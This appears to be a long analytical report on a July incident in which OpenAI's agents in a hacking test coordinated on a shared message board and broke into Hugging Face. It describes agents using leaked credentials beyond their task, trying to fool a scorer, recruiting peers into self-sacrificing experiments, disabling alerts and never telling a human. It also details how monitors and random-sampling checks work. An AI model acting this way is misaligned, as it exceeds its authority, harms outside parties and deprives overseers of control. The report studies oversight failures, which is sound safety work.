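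Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking into the program. Another agent later confirmed that it worked. The agents could have submitted these flags and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained this way. They used the word "poisoned" for agents that had already seen their flag, and thought these agents had probably lost their chance of passing.

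Much of the agents' work over the next four days therefore went into trying to fool a check that did not exist. Someone at OpenAI could have corrected the mistake in a sentence, but neither account mentions an agent asking how the scoring worked. No agent on the board could correct it either, because they had all drawn the same conclusion from the same paper.

### The turn to Hugging Face

On the morning of July 9, the founder came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that contained another model's attempts at a similar test. It asked the board whether anyone had login details. About a day later, an agent found and posted working credentials that people had accidentally exposed online.

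At first, most agents stayed with other projects. Only about 20% of the agents on the board had joined the effort by around 04:40 on July 11, when the agent that had found the credentials got Hugging Face's servers to reveal private data. Hundreds more joined after another agent repeated the method and posted it. By about 16:00, an agent was running its own commands on the servers, and in less than 13 hours the agents gained administrator access to several of Hugging Face's groups of machines.

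Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly. Agents that found the board during the attack usually joined quickly too. At the peak, about 60% of the board's traffic was about Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each agent's reasons for joining, with more than one reason allowed. The researchers did not have time to check the labels carefully.

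| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| See what was there | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The two accounts differ on the main motive. OpenAI describes agents that wanted to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think learning how to trick the scorer mattered more. The AI reader gave this as the main motive for about 60 of the 100 agents, and finding solutions or other agents' attempts as the main motive for about 30. Many agents already believed their task had no solution. However, the two motives are hard to separate, because another agent's transcript might reveal both a solution and how the scorer had judged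 it.

Around 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents stopped at once. They had not been discussing a shared deadline, so the researchers suspect that an outside process ended the runs. An AI analysis picked out eleven agents as the main coordinators of the attack, and all eleven had stopped by early that day.

The attack slowed but continued without them. Other agents copied private data and source code on July 12 and 13, and a new agent did much of the coordinating. The group therefore did not depend on any one leader, at least while the board still held the earlier agents' findings. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13, and one posted a note telling the others that a credential had stopped working. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until July 20.

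### How one agent came to direct others

About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent with the same task as the founder asked for the founder's notes. The newcomer had a much larger budget, so the founder decided the newcomer could take over the research. The founder posted a compressed file of its findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer read the file, dropped a line of inquiry that the founder had already finished, and continued from there. Termites also build on one another's work, but the founder wrote its notes for a particular successor.

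The successor then began to assign work to other agents. It reasoned that the group should find a way to delegate instead of doing everything itself, and that too many agents were duplicating one another's work. It sent hundreds of assignments, and many of the agents that accepted them passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that the researchers picked at random, nine had received a task that could be traced to the successor.

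Nobody had appointed this agent, but it had time to spare and the founder's notes, and other agents accepted its instructions. It sent only roughly 20% of all assignments on July 9 and about 5% by July 11, when other agents were directing the attack. One of them was the agent that had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers. Agents also specialised in different parts of the attack, which they called lanes.

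The successor did send some agents into Hugging Face's systems, in case the company also hosted the programs the agents were supposed to attack. The agents found no sign of this, and the successor seems to have stopped pursuing the possibility.

A chain of command also explains only part of the attack's growth. Three-quarters of the 100 agents in the table gave no sign of joining because of an assignment or a division of labour. They could see on the board what others were doing and chose to join in.

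### Rules for sharing the board

The agents' conventions spread much as they do in the naming game. On July 9, an agent created a folder as a personal mailbox and announced it, but no other agent ever used it. About five hours later, another agent came up with the same idea, apparently on its own, because the main list of messages had grown too long. Messages began to collect in its mailbox, and more mailboxes appeared. One agent saw a new mailbox, called it a new convention in its reasoning, and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries. Useful ideas could therefore fail on the board until enough agents had seen them in use.

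Other conventions determined who could change shared files. An agent could claim ownership of a file. It could also post HOLD to make others wait, VETO to block a plan, or STOP to end one. Once, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it, since only the owner was supposed to make changes. It looked up how long an agent had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

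The same rules could also make a bad plan appear to have consent. One agent posted a riskier proposal and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. When none did, the agent went ahead. Hundreds of agents were reading the board at different times, so 40 seconds of silence was almost no evidence of whether they agreed.

Agents also broke the rules. One complained in its reasoning that many others were ignoring a HOLD, though it continued to obey. Another found that someone had changed its files despite its own HOLD, decided the culprit was reckless or malicious, and began changing them back. Because anyone could post under any name, an agent could not be sure who had issued an order. On July 13, one admitted it had mistakenly posted under another agent's name and set off an action it had not intended.

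Some agents responded by signing their messages cryptographically so that others could tell who had sent them. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. But at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A signature also shows only which agent gave an order, not whether it had the right to give it, and none of these rules gave humans a say.

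### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. On July 9, agents tried to find out whether they could make their containers restart, and one urged another with little budget left to try it. The second agent announced what it was about to do and never posted again. Over the next ten minutes, the others expressed growing worry and eventually told everyone not to repeat the experiment.

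The successor later made some long-running agents recruiters, whose job was to find agents near the end of their budgets and persuade them to run such tests. One recruiter pressed a reluctant agent, telling it that it was poisoned and had nothing to lose, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should keep its promise.

Another agent still had a very large budget and worried about giving up its own chance. Others told it to go ahead. It eventually reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The researchers could not establish how that experiment ended.

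Not every agent was willing to take the risk. The agent that first proposed to others a way to report on the scorer after submitting an answer prepared an ambitious version for itself. It then estimated that the method might add less than 5% to its chance of passing but carried a risk of perhaps more than 20%, and removed it minutes before submitting.

The recruiters overcame the volunteer's dilemma by asking particular agents to volunteer, and they chose agents with little to lose. The group worked out for itself how to prevent diffusion of responsibility in its experiments, but neither account describes any attempt to choose an agent to inform a human.

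Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding. Agents preferred work that might help with their own tasks, but they shared discoveries freely and rarely asked for anything in return. Selfishness is therefore an unlikely reason for their silence towards humans.

### How much the coordination achieved

Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. The clearest examples are experiments that ended an agent's run. A lone agent cannot learn what happens after it submits its answer, because by then it has stopped. On the board, one agent could submit while another recorded the result. About half a dozen agents helped prepare one such test, which revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

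The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period the researchers examined. OpenAI writes that the collective "successfully completed its objectives". The break-in did succeed, but most agents did not achieve what they had joined the collective to do. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

There are good reasons to share that doubt. The agents' largest projects were based on the false belief about transcripts. Agents also claimed to see patterns in container restarts after only a few cases. One predicted a wave of restarts and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but the wave did not come at the predicted time. Some agents set off alarms meant to detect the scorer and had to apologise for the confusion. The AI agents that analysed the transcripts may also have made the group look more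 organised than it was, because they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

Coordination probably contributed more to the break-in. Different agents repeated the first method, found a stronger one and used it on more machines, and each could start from what others had posted. But the same agent found both the credentials and the first way into private data, so a single persistent agent might have got a long way by itself, though nobody has run the comparison that would show how far.

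### Did any agent tell a human?

The investigators looked for each stage between noticing a problem and reporting it, but they counted only some of them.

| Behaviour | What Wijk and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Recognised that the activity was out of scope | Often, in a check of 10 to 30 transcripts; no count |
| Declined to join the attack on ethical grounds | One clear case; no count |
| Considered telling a human | 3 to 6 cases in about 1,300 transcripts |
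| Tried to tell a human | None found |

Many agents understood that they had gone beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The researchers saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the test.

The agent that declined had worked out that another agent was uploading malicious datasets. It decided not to take part but, as in the *Avalon-M1* tests, did not report the activity. Other agents may also have refused, since up to 10% of the 533 established agents did not join, but nobody has counted how many of them objected and how many were busy. Another agent could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines and held back because of the ethical risk, but it continued to use the stolen credentials.

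An AI analysis of the few agents that thought about telling a human found three main reasons why they didn't. Some thought it wasn't their task. Others saw no way to do it, including one that had found evidence of a serious breach and wrote, "We can notify? No user." The rest posted their concern on the board instead. One of them posted an urgent call for containment after finding a private key in some logs, but only other agents could be expected to read it.

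It is unclear whether the agents had a proper way to reach a person, since neither account describes a tool for contacting OpenAI's staff. An agent could have put a warning in its final answer, but perhaps nobody would have read it in time. But the agents did write where people outside OpenAI could see. They asked the owners of restricted datasets for access, and one submitted a change to Hugging Face's code with a misleading description. They could have used the same places to warn Hugging Face, which had authority over its own systems. Wijk and colleagues found that even the agents that complained of having no way to reach a person did not look for one.

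One agent came close to contacting a person for a different purpose, to ask a researcher for access to a dataset. It had found that it could send email from a system the agents had broken into, and it asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO" on the plan. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. The agents could evidently restrain one another on ethical grounds, but the first agent had sought permission from peers who had no more authority over the matter than it did.

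Other agents treated the board the same way. One that had obtained credentials for a cloud service noted that there were no HOLDs and that the board did not prohibit using the credentials outside Hugging Face. It took this to mean it was free to find out what they gave access to. The DeepMind agent that decided the ban on cheating was a bluff had made a similar inference.

The agents do not seem to have stayed silent to deceive people. They worked hard to disguise their actions from the automated scorer, but the researchers found very little reasoning about hiding from humans. The agents seem hardly to have thought about people at all. It is therefore doubtful that the lack of a reporting tool was the whole problem, because it could not have deterred agents that never thought of telling anyone.

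A visible reporting channel might still have made the agents think of reporting. Some agents in the DeepMind experiment used their feedback tool to report cheating. But that experiment used a different model and included an explicit warning against cheating and a competition for problems, so the tool may not explain the reports.

The figure of three to six could also be too low. It comes from a search by GPT-5.6 Sol that returned ten results, some of them false positives. The model missed some of the agents' tampering in a similar search, so it may have missed passing thoughts about reporting too. It is less likely to have missed many actual reports, because a message that reached someone at OpenAI or Hugging Face should have left other traces.

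These findings fit the hypothesis that agents turn to one another instead of to a human, but they do not confirm it, because agents without the board might not have contacted a human either. In early May, before the first notes appeared in the store, an agent in training had an impossible task and tried on its own to break out of its restrictions. OpenAI does not mention that agent trying to tell anyone that its files were missing.

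### What made the agents behave this way

OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, a model that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its goal. Its report also describes habits that the model may have learned in training. The evidence for these causes varies considerably in strength.

Discussion on the board was strongly linked to impossible tasks. The tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of this difference may arise because an agent that solves its task can submit its answer and stop before it finds the board. Giving some agents a repaired version of the same task would have separated the effect of impossibility from the effect of extra time, but OpenAI did not do this.

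OpenAI also found that agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to use the board. Because OpenAI set the effort level itself, this comparison is closer to an experiment than the comparison of tasks. But an agent that works longer has more time both to become frustrated with its task and to stumble on the messages, and the result doesn't show which of these mattered.

The role of training is harder to assess. OpenAI reviewed its records and found agents that had earned rewards by exploiting their surroundings. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software by comparing its own version with a hidden original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI also found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more often as training went on, during one of the training runs behind the research model. These rewards plausibly taught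 the model to look for a way round an impossible task. But OpenAI does not report training a similar model without them, so their effect on the events of July is an inference.

Only part of the explanation based on collaboration has been observed. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool. It found that agents in training sometimes set up unofficial channels when they didn't have the tool, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication did not become more common overall during the run that OpenAI examined, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Willison suspected something similar of the agents on the German wiki. OpenAI also believes the habit grew out of training with the official tool, but it reports no test of this, and Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover the question.

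About 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so traits peculiar to the research model can't explain all of the agents' behavior. The two models may have learned some of the same habits, since OpenAI saw improvised channels while training more than one model. Comparing how readily each model joined would help, but neither account gives the number of agents OpenAI launched on each model, which the comparison would require.

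Most agents seem to have kept the aim they arrived with and adopted the board's idea of how to achieve it, though some may also have taken on aims from one another. Nearly all of the 100 agents in the sample hoped to learn something about the scorer, which would have helped with their own tasks, and only 21 mentioned helping others. Some thought that Hugging Face might host part of the scorer or give them a way to reach it. The timing suggests that the board strongly influenced the agents, because most joined the attack within hours of seeing a method that worked. One agent admitted that the attack was out of scope but gave two reasons to continue: "task impossible, peers doing it".

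The agents that sacrificed their own tasks are better evidence that some agents adopted the group's aims, because they gave up a chance of achieving the result OpenAI had asked for. But most of the known volunteers believed they had little chance left, so they may have been willing to help the group without putting its interests above their own tasks.

OpenAI reports only one experiment, a test it built after the incident to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary runs, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the standing instructions and harness (the software around the model) that OpenAI uses in its products, instead of the sparse ones it uses for research. This suggests that much of the behaviour could have been avoided without retraining the model. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the harness together and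 does not name the model it tested. The test also measured only whether agents attacked, so it does not show whether better instructions would have led any of them to tell a human about the others.

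## How a warning travels from an agent to a person who can act

If one of the July agents had decided to warn someone, its message would still have had to reach a person able to stop the test. In a large organisation, that can take several handovers. A worker agent tells a coordinator agent, which passes the report to an automated filter. The filter forwards serious cases to the staff on call, who take them to somebody with authority to stop the work.

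### What each handover loses

Losses multiply along this route. If each of its four links passes on 90% of the valid reports it receives, about 66% of the valid reports agents decide to make reach the person in charge. If agents also notice only 90% of problems and decide to report 90% of those, that person learns of about 53% of all problems.

The calculation assumes that each link loses a tenth of the reports it receives, independently of the other links. If all four links lose the same reports, perhaps because those reports are badly worded, as many as 90% arrive. An early link can also cause a later one to lose a report. Suppose a worker in the invoice team writes that an account number doesn't match the supplier's record, and the coordinator shortens this to "minor data issue". The filter then ranks the message as unimportant, which is reasonable given the words it received. To trace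 the failure, an investigator would need to see the message as it stood at every link.

Delays at each link add up too. A warning that passes through four links, each taking an hour, takes four hours to arrive. The agents in July took less than 13 hours to get from their first command on Hugging Face's servers to administrator access.

### Twelve false alarms a day

Making agents readier to report creates the opposite problem, which is more alarms than staff can check. If 1,200 agents, about as many as used the July message board, each raise a false alarm on 1% of days, staff receive 12 a day. At half an hour each, these take six hours to check. With 20,000 agents, staff would receive 200 a day, which would take 100 hours. Reid and colleagues include "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they examine.

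The effect on the people who read the alarms may matter more than the hours they spend on them. If agents report one real problem every ten days, 120 of every 121 alarms are false, and a person who dismissed them all unread would be right 99% of the time. A filter that removed 95% of the false alarms, but also 10% of the valid reports, would leave six false alarms in ten days. About one alarm in eight would then be real, which would give staff a reason to read them.

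False alarms from copies of one model are also likely to arrive together. An average of 12 a day could mean that all 1,200 agents raise the same alarm on one day in a hundred, perhaps because a tool has broken. Merging duplicates would turn that day's reports into a single case, though it could hide a report from an agent that saw something different.

OpenAI uses a system to monitor its internal coding agents. According to LLMBase, about 1,000 conversations needed human review, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none reached the highest level of severity. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported through formal channels, but this is a fairly weak test because employees can report only what they happen to see.

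### The signs that reached OpenAI

OpenAI received several warnings before and during the July incident.

| Date | Sign | Origin | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Staff | None described |
| June 27 | Agents scanning the internal network | Monitoring tool | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
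| July 4 and 5 | The store of software packages stopped working | Breakdown, then a monitoring alert | Staff took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The victim | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Unusual account activity linked to the store | Monitoring tool | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

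These warnings show what happened to warnings once they reached people. None of them came from an agent, so they are not evidence that agents are willing to report.

By late May, one team at OpenAI had seen the company's models reaching the open internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company knew. But OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told, and a team's knowledge helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it.

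By June 27, the on-call responders had worked out that agents in the ExploitGym test were using the package store as a message board and as a way to move around the network. But OpenAI writes that when staff were repairing the store on July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why the messages mattered. The repairs blocked the weaknesses that staff had found, but the agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8 and were writing to one another again that afternoon.

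The decision to let the test continue may have been more reasonable than it now appears. ExploitGym measures hacking ability, so staff may have thought a network scan was part of the agents' assigned task. OpenAI does not explain the decision or say how many other alerts the same people handled that week. If nearly all of those alerts were false, letting a test continue would usually have been right. The company says only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

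An honest report from an agent might have changed the decision, because the responders apparently didn't know that the agents had gained administrator rights over the store on June 26. Staff found evidence of this only after the breakdown, nine days later. An agent has a record of what it did and why, not just the traffic that a monitor captures.

On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 passwords, keys and other secrets that OpenAI had stored, including credentials for its monitoring tool. By 15:59, they controlled the machine running their container, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account. Staff began stopping the test at 17:37. The alert came early enough to prevent most of this, so the damage that day resulted from the delay in acting on it.

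### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI has reversed its rule for uncertain alerts and now expects security and research staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after monitoring detects concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. It is also working on software to end a test if nobody answers the page.

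This makes a missed warning less likely but a false one more disruptive, because any alarm that staff can't dismiss in half an hour interrupts research. The company therefore depends on its filters. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that come before any human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* explains how they work. Simple classifiers look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, and they raise many false alarms so that they miss less. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. In sensitive cases, a further check compares the transcript with network records.

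The classifiers could miss an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, so OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that they pass as harmless. Any one of these transcripts has only a 5% chance of being reviewed, but if 60 agents do the same thing, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Random checks are therefore much better at finding misbehaviour shared by many agents than misbehaviour by a single agent, provided the reviewer recognises it. OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal coding traffic skip the classifiers and go to the reviewer.

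Once a warning reaches someone who can act, OpenAI has a way to stop the job quickly. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a service that every research job must consult before a model can produce output. When a person or an automated system decides to end a job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all the jobs stop. If the decision had taken half an hour, OpenAI could still have halted the July 19 test before the agents reached the stored secrets.

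The company also plans to define which behaviour requires escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may decide to pause the work. That could close the gap between on-call staff and leaders. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that a framework from September lets any employee flag a misaligned model for investigation and ask for public disclosure, although technical staff decide whether to publish.

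Nearly all of this improves the handling of warnings from monitors and employees. The new escalation protocol covers problems that monitors or employees detect, but does not mention reports from agents. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists failures that the company tests for, such as getting round restrictions and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. The list, which is not complete, does not include failing to tell a human about another agent's misconduct.

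### Has the new system worked?

OpenAI has published two results. When it replayed the agents' recorded activity from July through the new monitors, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. The second result is from a real case in September, when a model in training found a way onto the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

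The replay is the weaker evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that it was not running its misalignment monitors on the July test, so almost any working monitor would have been an improvement. The company built the new monitors knowing what had happened and ran the replay itself, and no independent check has been published. More importantly, a replay can show only that an alert would have gone out, not that anyone would have acted on it. An alert also went out on June 27, and the test continued.

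In the September case, people responded to an alert about an incident they hadn't seen before. Someone looked at it within 18 minutes of the breach, and the company acted on what it found. But one success doesn't show how often the monitors miss something. *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*, a news report from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина, says that two outside testers, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's safety systems for three weeks and found weaknesses.

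Agents can also damage the filter. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did this during two internal coding tasks, and that the company had no satisfying explanation. Passi and Singh describe an older case, from tests of a research agent that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. The agent was supposed to stop and report when an experiment ran too long, but it tried to edit the code to extend the time limit instead. A limit meant to bring in a person has to be somewhere the agent can't change it.

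### Routes for groups of agents

A company can improve the route a warning takes by naming a reporter, letting agents bypass the coordinator, and giving the recipient clear duties. The volunteer's dilemma and the safety lead that made teams of coders safer both support naming a reporter, but every report then depends on that one agent. Two reporters that each pass on 90% of what they learn would together pass on 99% if they failed independently, but copies of one model may fail together. A second reporter running on a different model would therefore be a better backup than another copy.

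People also can't appoint a reporter for a group they don't know exists. Nobody at OpenAI could have appointed one for the July message board, since the agents were supposed to be working alone. Each isolated copy would have needed its own way to contact a person. That channel should identify the sender automatically, because agents on the board could post under any name.

Suppose an agent sends every report by the normal route and also by a direct line that delivers 90% of them. If the two fail independently, adding the direct line has the following results.

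| Route | Valid reports that reach someone with authority |
|---|---|
| Through the coordinator and the filter | 66% |
| With an extra line from the worker to the filter | 79% |
| With an extra line from the worker to on-call staff | 88% |

The line to on-call staff does best, but it brings back the 12 false alarms a day. A sensible compromise would let every report bypass the coordinator but let only a short list of emergencies, such as an agent outside its sandbox, bypass the filter too. Neither line can raise the total above 90%, because every report still has to get from the on-call staff to the person in charge.

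Experiments give only indirect support for letting agents report straight to a person. The teams of coders and the simulated consultancies give reason not to make a warning depend on other agents, but neither experiment had a person receiving the warnings, so they can't show how many more reports a direct line would deliver.

Who should receive a report depends on who governs the agents. If one organisation controls every agent, which Reid and colleagues call the singular tier, it is enough to tell an agent's owner. In their federated tier, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and the report may also have to reach the platform's operator or another owner.

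The July attack fell between these tiers because OpenAI controlled all the agents but Hugging Face owned the systems they damaged. Each company had part of the evidence. They found the connection on July 20, when OpenAI discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. The companies might have found the link sooner if they had had an agreed way to exchange such details.

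Some reports should also go to a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But The Next Web points out that this duty applies only once a model is on the market, and the research model behind most of the attack was never put on the market.

### Oversight in name only

Even if every report is delivered, the reports protect nobody unless someone reads them in time. DeepMind's agents filed complaints that no one read until the experiment was over. Passi and Singh call oversight "nominal" when it looks like supervision but the person lacks what they need to act. Their examples are a pause button, an approval prompt and a progress report. A pause button is little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

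Some argue that companies often rely on the user to keep a system safe without giving her the time, information or authority to do so, and that when something goes wrong she becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure that others helped cause. The on-call staff of June 27 could easily be blamed in this way. They gave the advice, but other people had decided how to monitor the test and had left it unclear when a responder should stop a test.

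Better agents may make this worse. Passi and Singh note that people become complacent about a system that nearly always works, so a rare failure is harder to catch. They recommend deliberate points of friction, where a person can inspect or halt the work, but accept that agents lose much of their value if someone has to review every action. Their evidence is fieldwork, partly with a biology team that examined agents' work after each run rather than live. It helps explain why supervision is difficult, but it doesn't measure how much their remedies would help.

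The proposed duties for organisations that use agents are to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene, give them access to incident records, arrange independent review, and set clear procedures for reporting failures. Handling 12 false alarms a day takes six hours, and oversight is only nominal if an organisation doesn't give somebody that time.

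Written duties may not be enough if the people who receive a warning don't want to stop the work. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in October 2026. Robinson argues that the problem goes deeper than specific rules or laws, to the companies' culture. OpenAI's account of June and July describes poor coordination and unclear responsibility, but doesn't give enough detail to tell whether pressure to finish the tests also contributed.

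An organisation can test how warnings reach someone who can act by having a worker agent send a planted warning on an ordinary night, without telling the staff on call. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. A planted warning would also test the handovers between people and measure how long the last person takes to stop the job.

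## What a single incident can and cannot establish

The July attack is the best documented case of agents coordinating outside an experiment, but it is only one case. People cite it to support four claims that need different kinds of evidence: that groups of agents can organise against their instructions, that they often will, that impossible tasks drive them to it, and that agents in ordinary products will do the same.

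| Claim | What one case can contribute |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is possible | Proof, if the record is sound |
| It occurs at a certain rate | Very little, unless we know how many groups could have behaved this way |
| Something in particular causes it | Reasons to drop some explanations and favour others |
| It will occur elsewhere | Little directly, because this depends on the cause |

OpenAI and Hugging Face had different interests and separate records, and they describe the same attack, so the proof that such an incident can happen does not depend only on OpenAI's account. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's own analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

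One reliable log can show that an agent broke into a server, but to show that no agent told a human, investigators need a complete record of what every agent wrote.

### Finding causes in one case

Historians and political scientists often have to explain an event they can't repeat, such as the outbreak of a war. One of their methods is process tracing, in which they follow the steps that led to the event and ask which explanation best predicts the evidence at each step. In a 1997 guide to research methods, Stephen Van Evera distinguished tests by how strongly they can confirm or rule out an explanation. An explanation that fails a "hoop test" is ruled out, but passing does little to confirm it. Passing a "smoking-gun test" strongly supports an explanation, while failing one weakens it only a little.

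The July agents could already work out the flag for any task, so the idea that they attacked Hugging Face simply to get their flags fails a hoop test. One agent justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it". This is closer to a smoking gun for peer influence, because it would be an odd thing to write if the other agents had no influence on it. But it is evidence about only one agent, and only if that agent's written reasoning reflects what drove its behaviour.

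The strength of any piece of evidence depends on how likely it is under each explanation:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if A is true) / P(evidence if B is true)

Finding no reports to humans is weak evidence about whether the message board replaced contact with humans (A) or these agents would have told nobody anyway (B). Suppose A and B start out equally likely, and the chance of finding no reports is 95% under A and 99% under B. Finding none then lowers the probability of A from 50% to 49%. The percentages are invented, but any plausible ones give a similar result, because silence is likely under both hypotheses.

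We would learn much more from seeing an agent start writing to a person and then switch to the board. If that had a 20% chance under A and 2% under B, seeing it would raise the probability of A from 50% to 91%. The July agents that thought of telling a human and posted on the board instead come close to this, but the board may have been the only place they could see to post a concern.

### Was July a likely place for an attack?

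The political scientist Harry Eckstein argued in 1975 that a theory gains most from a case where it seemed least likely to hold. The July attack was nearly the opposite kind of case for the theory that agents will attack outside systems, because the conditions favored an attack. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, given it a hacking test with many impossible tasks, and left out its usual safeguards. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products allow. The attack is therefore little evidence about agents that work without any of these conditions.

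The agents had no known tool for telling a human, so their silence is weak evidence about what agents would do if they had a clear way to reach someone.

Other events extend some of the findings to different tasks. The agents on the German wiki had questions about statistics, so unauthorised coordination can happen outside hacking tests. OpenAI says that in May an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face login it had found exposed online to look for a protein database file it needed. Two weeks later, other agents used six exposed logins to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this with the break-in that Hugging Face disclosed in July. But OpenAI trained all these agents, so the events cannot show how another developer's agents would behave.

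### Why 1,200 agents are not 1,200 observations

A survey of 1,200 people from two households tells us less than a survey of 1,200 strangers, because people in a household tend to be alike. The July agents were also alike, since they were mostly copies of one model, worked on similar tasks and read the same board. Their effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would provide as much information, is therefore smaller than the number of agents.

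Suppose the question is what share of agents report a problem, and the correlation between any two agents' behaviour is r. If v is the variance of one agent's behaviour, the variance of the average over n agents is

(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The average of m independent observations has a variance of v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The effective number of independent agents, m, depends on r, the correlation between the agents' behavior. For 1,200 agents, m is about 20 if r is 0.05 and about 2 if r is 0.5. Adding more agents barely helps, because m can't exceed 1/r. If r is 0.05, doubling the group to 2,400 still leaves m at about 20.

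A correlation of 0.05 is small. If agents report 10% of the time on average, learning that one agent reported raises the chance that another did from 10% to 14.5%. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance rises to 55%.

These values of r are illustrations, since nobody has measured the correlation among the July agents. Observing one group isn't enough to measure it, because even if all the agents in that group agreed, a second group might have agreed on something else. The correlation also differs between behaviours. For example, copies may nearly all miss the same problem but vary widely in when they find the board.

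The July incident involved only one large group of isolated agents, so it is weak evidence of how often such groups produce a report to a human.

### What zero reports leaves open

Finding no reports does not mean that the true rate is zero. If each of n independent runs has a probability p of producing a report, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with zero is usually taken to be the one that makes this chance 5%:

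(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. In 1983, James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors, who might otherwise conclude that a treatment was safe because it had harmed none of a few patients. With 20 independent runs, the rule gives 15%, and solving the equation exactly gives about 14%.

| Correlation between agents | Effective sample size | Highest rate compatible with zero reports |
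|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 0.01 | 92 | 3% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 78% |

The table is an illustration, not an estimate for the July agents. It combines two formulas roughly, because the effective sample size describes averages and only approximates the chance of seeing no reports. But it shows how much the conclusion depends on r, which nobody knows. Someone who treats the agents as independent would conclude that fewer than one in 400 would report. If r is 0.05, agents that report one time in ten on average could quite easily have made no reports in July.

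### The agents outside the record

The transcripts are not a fair sample of the agents, although the calculation so far assumes they are. Wijk and colleagues first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. OpenAI later added an overlapping set of 1,196, found by searching for the name of the board's folder. The second set represents the board's users well, but not the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched.

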